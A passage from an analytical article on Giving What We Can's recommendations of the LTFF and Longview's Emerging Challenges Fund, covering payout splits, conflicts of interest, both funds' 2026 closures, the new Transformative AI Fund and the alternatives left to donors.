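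A better reason came up in a dispute over GWWC's plan to divide another new fund, for animal welfare, between EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund and the charity The Humane League. One reader asked why GWWC did not let the Animal Welfare Fund manage all the money, since it could support The Humane League itself if that was the best use. Hoeijmakers answered that GWWC could not justify calling either option better, and that it wanted to serve donors with different views, some of whom might trust grantmakers' judgement less. The same reasoning applies to the two catastrophic-risk funds. If donors to a pooled fund disagree about whether to support individuals or organisations, or about how much should go to AI, the fund can reasonably put some money towards each view.

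GWWC did not always treat uncertainty this way. In 2024 it evaluated a global health fund run by Founders Pledge and could not justifiably conclude that it was competitive with GiveWell. Whitfield and Hoeijmakers (2024), in *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, stressed that the fund might well be competitive, but GWWC left it off the list and gave it no share of the money. GWWC had specific grounds for doubt, including errors in the fund's cost-effectiveness calculations and the departure of its senior researcher. But the burden of proof also differed. The health fund had to match an evaluator that GWWC already relied on, whereas GWWC assessed the LTFF and Longview's fund together and did not require either to match the other. If GWWC had approved one of them a year earlier, the same inability to compare them could have kept the other off the list.

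### The conflict of interest and the handover

GWWC was judging a fund it had started and whose grant reports it had written. Townsend, who wrote the launch announcement with two others, disclosed this conflict of interest at the start of his evaluation.

Partway through the evaluation, GWWC agreed to hand the fund over to Longview. Townsend admitted that GWWC was then slow to decide whether it was evaluating the fund or Longview as a whole. GWWC published its results on 22 November 2023, referring to the fund as the Longtermism Fund. On 28 November it told past donors that the fund was now called the Emerging Challenges Fund.

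GWWC had no role in the fund after the handover, but it still had an interest in having been right to create it. One of its reasons for recommending the fund was also partly circular. GWWC had designed the fund in 2022 as a default for a wide range of donors, and in 2023 it counted this design in the fund's favour when choosing recipients for its new default fund. Townsend mentioned the overlap and still thought it was an advantage. Any bias from this conflict of interest would have favoured Longview, so a donor who worries about it has some reason to lean towards the LTFF.

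A second conflict of interest affected both funds. GWWC, Longview and EA Funds were all projects of one legal entity, Effective Ventures. This could have made GWWC readier than an outsider such as Founders Pledge to recommend both funds, though it gave GWWC no reason to prefer one to the other. *GWWC's new recommendations and cause area funds* (Hoeijmakers, Townsend and Alana HF, 2023) had just announced two catastrophic-risk recommendations, both for funds under Effective Ventures. Andrew Gimber, a reader, asked what would happen if GWWC concluded that another grantmaker under Effective Ventures was allocating money poorly. Hoeijmakers replied that the projects had separate management and that nobody pressed GWWC to recommend EA Funds. He pointed to the criticisms in the published evaluations, which were specific. EV UK (2023), the British arm of Effective Ventures, reported that its trustees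 had decided that November to turn all its projects into independent organisations.

### Advice to donors after the evaluation

GWWC listed the differences between the funds so that donors could decide which suited their own values and assumptions.

| Difference | Longview's fund | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Share going to AI | Smaller | Larger |
| Typical recipient | Larger organisations, for projects, staff or other costs | Individuals and newer or smaller projects |
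| Grantmaking process | Less room for improvement | More room for improvement |
| Time spent on each grant | More | Less |
| Effect on other funders | More likely to displace their money | More likely to fund work that would otherwise go unfunded |

Townsend considered the first three most important, though the gap in AI's share had largely closed by 2025. The third does little to help a donor choose, since he had just explained that a better process did not imply more cost-effective grants. The last should have ranked higher, because it affects which project a donor actually pays for. On its page about the Emerging Challenges Fund, Giving What We Can told donors that they might object to this displacement if their values differed from those of the major funders, and suggested looking through Open Philanthropy's grants to check. A donor who liked those grants could largely ignore the issue,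 while one who disliked them had a strong reason to choose the LTFF.

GWWC offered the Risks and Resilience Fund to undecided donors. In the question-and-answer session, Townsend said he would probably give everything to that fund if he were donating that day.

### The Risks and Resilience Fund

GWWC created the fund in November 2023 because donors often did not know how to choose between top-rated funds in the same field. It pooled donations and planned to pay them out every quarter according to its latest evaluations, so monthly donors would never need to switch funds. One reader thought another fund under Effective Ventures would add cost and confusion. Hoeijmakers, who with colleagues had presented the fund as a convenience, now added that it could draw on many grantmakers, whereas EA Funds relied on a small set of managers and mostly considered projects that applied. But every payout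 up to July 2026 went to the same two funds.

The first two rounds, in 2024, distributed $212,037 and £82,689 in equal halves. The list of later payments in Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* looks less even, especially in the second half of 2025. In December of that year the LTFF received $376,775.23 and Longview only $26,636.92. The difference disappears once the earlier dollar payments are included:

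| Month in 2025 | To Longview's fund | To the LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| July | $325,155.74 | – |
| October | $24,982.57 | – |
| December | $26,636.92 | $376,775.23 |
| Total | $376,775.23 | $376,775.23 |

GWWC said the LTFF's payment included amounts from previous months, which it attributed to EA Funds' merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The payments in pounds follow the same pattern, and a larger payment to Longview in March 2026 made the euro totals equal. From October 2024 to July 2026, each fund received exactly $619,455.74, £174,895.16 and €61,088.03, although the LTFF waited five months for the money matching Longview's July payment.

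The equal split also mattered much more to the smaller fund. From March to October 2025, GWWC's fund paid Longview about $600,000 at that year's exchange rates, equivalent to two-fifths of the $1.5 million that Longview reported for the year but only about a tenth of what the LTFF had been granting annually in 2023 and early 2024. Townsend had written that GWWC might change the split if its money became a large proportion of either fund's grantmaking. This had arguably happened with Longview's fund by 2025, but GWWC kept the equal split.

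### Longview's advice to large donors

In November 2025 Longview Philanthropy strongly encouraged anyone giving more than $100,000 to contact its advisers. It mainly offered these donors access to three private funds, for frontier AI, digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally) and nuclear weapons policy. Longview sent reports on the funds only to their donors, which allowed it to support confidential, ambitious or riskier projects.

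The Emerging Challenges Fund had a narrower choice of grantees than the private funds, because each one now needed a public case that would appeal to a wide range of donors. The fund had been created to make grants that met this requirement, yet Longview was steering its largest donors towards funds without it. Longview evidently thought some worthwhile projects did not fit the public fund, though this does not show that the private grants were better. Smaller donors who agreed with Longview could turn to the LTFF, which accepted projects that were hard to explain.

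### No second evaluation

GWWC did not re-examine either fund in 2024 or 2025. Its three evaluations in 2024 covered the Founders Pledge health fund and two programmes of Animal Charity Evaluators. In 2025 it spent about 20 researcher-days on each of two global health evaluators, GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, according to GWWC's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*. Donors in both years were therefore following recommendations based on GWWC's 2023 evaluation.

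Whitfield and Hoeijmakers stopped recommending The Humane League in 2024, partly because the evidence was out of date, but kept recommending the Animal Welfare Fund because they expected a grantmaker's approach to change more slowly than a single charity's work. This argument for keeping older recommendations is weaker for the two catastrophic-risk funds, because after the evaluation Longview's fund moved heavily towards AI and the LTFF continued its separation from Open Philanthropy. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed both funds among the priorities to re-evaluate next, but EA Funds and Longview announced the closures before the re-evaluation could begin.

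## The closure of both funds in 2026 and the choices left to donors

On 11 August 2026 Caleb Parikh announced that he and the LTFF's other managers were stepping back and the fund would close. EA Funds opened a successor the same morning, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Longview closed the Emerging Challenges Fund at about the same time. It said in an undated notice that it had stopped taking new donations, but that gifts already in progress would count towards a last round of grants if Giving What We Can (GWWC) received them by 30 September.

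### Longview's reasons

Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains the closure in one sentence: running a public fund across several causes takes sustained time and attention, and Longview's comparative advantage is in advising major donors.

Both things were probably true in August 2022, when the fund opened. Longview later took over the grant reports from GWWC, and its work for large donors grew. Its private fund for AI supported 18 organisations in the nine months to September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. That was three times as many as the Emerging Challenges Fund supported in all of 2025. One donor at the private funds' $100,000 threshold gave as much as about 145 average donors to the public fund. A staff shortage is unlikely to fully explain the closure, since Longview had just expanded to six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear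 weapons.

The fund was meant to make grants that small donors could understand, to organisations that would benefit from having many backers. Longview did not claim that either need had gone away. Longview referred donors to GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund, which it had not evaluated in depth.

### Why the LTFF's managers stopped

Parikh (2026), in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, gave several reasons for closing the LTFF and warned that the other managers might not share them all. When the LTFF began in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026, other grantmakers had large programmes for technical research, policy, career changes and building up the field, and funders were asking how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

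The LTFF had specialised in filling gaps left by larger funders, so the new programmes weakened the case for it. But on the same day, EA Funds said early-stage funding needed many more funders. It argued that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that many institutions do not make grants of that size. Both can be true if the new programmes mostly pay for research and training while new organisations still struggle to get started. Even so, an LTFF grant for a career change was more likely in 2026 than in 2023 to replace money that another funder would have given.

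Parikh also doubted that the field's main need was more hours spent evaluating grants. He put more weight on noticing important considerations that others had overlooked, and thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop that skill. He argued that full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, and that past commitments make it hard for them to change course. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who did such work for most of the week and made grants part-time. He and his colleagues now had other work that seemed more valuable than making grants directly. Oliver Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several funders can make grants together.

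The last reason was legal and institutional. In 2020 Habryka had counted the fund's ability to pay individuals among its advantages. Six years later Parikh listed grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy as legally complex, and said others carried risks to the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which EA Funds had merged with. Most of the LTFF's grants caused no such problems, but those that did included many of the ones he was most excited about, and he found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to fit what CEA could handle. He called this a reasonable trade for CEA but not one he wanted to make. Of all his reasons, this one most undermines the fund's original purpose, because the fund had offered donors a way to support unusual grants that others could not make.

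EA Funds could have kept the LTFF name and appointed new managers. Parikh objected that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team would have started with a reputation it had not earned.

### Where the remaining money went

Of the roughly $3.7 million left in the LTFF, its managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, listed about $2 million from the LTFF for the platform's first round, which would leave about $800,000 for the fund's ordinary grants process. Parikh thought this division respected what donors had wanted and would let the managers finish without significantly lowering their standards.

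Longview planned to spend the rest of the Emerging Challenges Fund in a final round in late 2026. It promised a grant report before the end of the year. On 21 November, its notice still described the report as forthcoming.

On Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and funders decide which evaluators to follow and how much money to give based on each one's rankings. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The method comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and funders have distributed more than $100 million through earlier versions of the software.

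Suppose the LTFF brings $2 million and another funder $10 million, and both want a project to receive $120,000. The LTFF pays $20,000 and the other funder $100,000. If the other funder would otherwise have paid the whole amount, the LTFF's share frees $20,000 for that funder's next choice. But the LTFF also saves money on popular projects and can spend it on ones that only its own managers rank highly. The arrangement therefore preserved more of the LTFF's old role if its managers' rankings were unusual.

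Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz headed his tentative list of funders, with Tallinn giving $10 million if others gave as much and Moskovitz giving about $5 million. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided the round's grants and published a report on them.

### The conflict of interest

Habryka managed the LTFF, ran the platform that received much of its money, and was one of the evaluators recommending grants there. Parikh was another evaluator and directed the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which planned to put about $2 million into the same round. To avoid the appearance of a conflict, Lightcone waived its usual charges of 3 per cent for the platform and 2 per cent for evaluators on the LTFF's contribution, or about $100,000 on $2 million.

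A commenter on the EA Forum welcomed the waiver but thought it did not address the larger problem of bias in who received the money. The commenter expected many grantees to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them because the field was so small, and considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

That assessment is fair, and it applied to the LTFF throughout its life, since finding references through personal contacts had been one of its strengths. Habryka's stake in the platform's success was new. The LTFF's money made the first round larger, and the waiver did not cover fees on other funders' money. But the listed funders would have met Tallinn's condition without the LTFF, and the managers had a plain reason to choose a system that already held most of their applications.

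### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund keeps the LTFF's open applications and its preference for small, early grants. It differs most in who makes the decisions.

| | LTFF | Transformative AI Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Longtermist projects of any kind, in practice mostly AI | AI safety and governance; biosecurity and nuclear work only where it involves AI |
| Staff | Managers who mostly did other work | A full-time head, with a second full-time post advertised |
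| Grant size | Average of about $42,000 | Typically under $150,000, rarely over $300,000 |
| Public reports | Irregular, covering 11 to 16 months each | Quarterly, at least at first |

Lowe Lundin, who heads the fund, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. Parikh stayed on as an adviser. A small share of grants may go to questions other than catastrophic risk, such as digital sentience.

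EA Funds modelled the change on its Animal Welfare Fund, whose recent success it credited mainly to a full-time leader who hired a strong team. That explanation is nearly the opposite of Parikh's view that good judgement comes from working in the field, though he conceded that small grants made within CEA benefit greatly from dedicated staff. Full-time managers should find it easier to fix the two faults GWWC identified in the LTFF in 2023, slow replies and thin records of reasoning. It is harder to predict whether they will also spot the odd project that a working researcher would have recognised. The fund's first grants will provide little evidence on this, because EA Funds expects most of them to achieve little or nothing and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest.

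The case for giving to the fund now rather than later depends on a forecast. EA Funds cited an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. The field would then lack organisations able to use the money. Because organisations take time to build, a small grant in 2026 might create one that could use a large grant later. If the money arrives more slowly, there is less reason to hurry, though new projects will still need a first funder.

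The promised reports will break grants down by cause and size, explain a representative selection, and include private grants in the totals. This would be an improvement on the LTFF, which left some grantees out of its public reports altogether. EA Funds declined to promise applicants a response time until it could keep to one. It asked donors to judge the fund by its quarterly reports. The first was due before the end of 2026 and had not appeared by early December.

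### Why GWWC's recommendation lapsed

GWWC had recommended the LTFF since 2023, but it declined to transfer the recommendation to the new fund. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* explains that the new fund had different managers and a somewhat different remit, and had not yet built up a record of grants to examine. This is consistent with GWWC's original evaluation, much of which assessed the LTFF managers' process and reasoning.

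GWWC saw a positive signal in the managers' decision to hand over roughly $1 million that they could have granted themselves. The signal is real but modest, because the managers were leaving and had limited time to spend the balance. Parikh had also said that one advantage of the plan was not having to lower the bar for grants much. The $1 million was therefore worth less to the managers than the same sum would have been in 2023, when the LTFF was putting good applications on hold.

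GWWC offers the new fund on its platform as a "supported" programme, meaning one that works on an important problem and whose approach looks reasonably promising from public information. A recommendation requires an evaluation of whoever chooses the grants.

### What happens to new donations

The Risks and Resilience Fund lost both of the recipients it had supported since it began. How GWWC handles a donation now depends on when it arrived. GWWC said that gifts received before October 2026 would still go to the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund, because both could use the money well in their final rounds. Much of the LTFF's balance was going through Lightcone Commons, which did not exist when GWWC evaluated the LTFF, although the LTFF's managers still made the final decisions about the LTFF's share.

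The plan for gifts from October onwards depends on evaluations. GWWC would have preferred to complete several in 2026 and approached eight evaluators as candidates, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. GWWC did not explain each of the others' positions. The Transformative AI Fund, which has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, had only just opened and needed time to make some grants. GWWC aimed to finish evaluating the nuclear fund by December and still listed the evaluation as under way in early November.

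If the nuclear fund passes, it will probably receive a share of the money given in the last quarter of 2026. It will not receive all of it, because GWWC wants the Risks and Resilience Fund to serve donors with different views about which risks matter most. GWWC will hold the rest until it finishes its evaluations in early 2027, and expects to resume quarterly payments from the second quarter. If no evaluator passes, GWWC's researchers expect to consult experts and choose projects themselves.

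A gift made in October 2026 might therefore sit unspent for six months or more. A donor who has no strong view and trusts GWWC's research loses little by waiting for a better-informed choice. The delay matters more to a donor who accepts Ransohoff's argument, as EA Funds reported it, that the next 12 to 18 months will disproportionately determine whether the field grows large enough in time. GWWC still calls its fund the best public option for donors who want to follow its research, and suggests alternatives for those who want faster grants or hold a particular view of the risks.

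### Three alternatives without a recommendation

GWWC names three funds that it has not evaluated. The Transformative AI Fund is the closest to the LTFF in what it supports, and it suits donors whose main concern is AI and who can accept that most of the projects they fund will fail. Donors who valued the LTFF for its managers may prefer the AI Risk Mitigation Fund or Lightcone Commons, where some of those managers planned to continue. Lightcone Commons is for people giving away at least $100,000 a year.

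Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund is closer to the Emerging Challenges Fund, since it covers AI, biological and nuclear risks and mostly supports established organisations. It suits donors who think reducing those risks depends on relations between the great powers. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists ten grants that year, worth $1.67 million in all, including $250,000 for talks between American, Chinese and Russian experts and $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war. Anyone can donate, and Founders Pledge covers the running costs.

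The fund also had about $7.5 million unspent in December 2025, more than twice what it had ever granted. Founders Pledge planned to spend the vast majority of it in the following quarters. Until it does, a small donation is unlikely to change which grants the fund can afford, so it makes sense for donors to check the current balance before giving.

Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund suits donors who want to concentrate on nuclear war, including escalation control and NATO-Russia relations. GWWC's 2023 work is more relevant to this fund than to the Transformative AI Fund, because it examined Longview's grantmaking as a whole and the nuclear fund's two managers also helped run the Emerging Challenges Fund. Small donors can give through GWWC's platform, but this is one of Longview's private funds, so outsiders can learn less about its grants than about those of the fund Longview closed.

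The Founders Pledge and Longview nuclear programmes overlap. Both organisations helped found the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which awarded $5.4 million to 12 projects in its first round, so a donor who splits a gift between their two funds may support some of the same projects through both. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the consortium had received more than $68 million in promising proposals. That suggests room for more money, though "promising" is the funders' own description.
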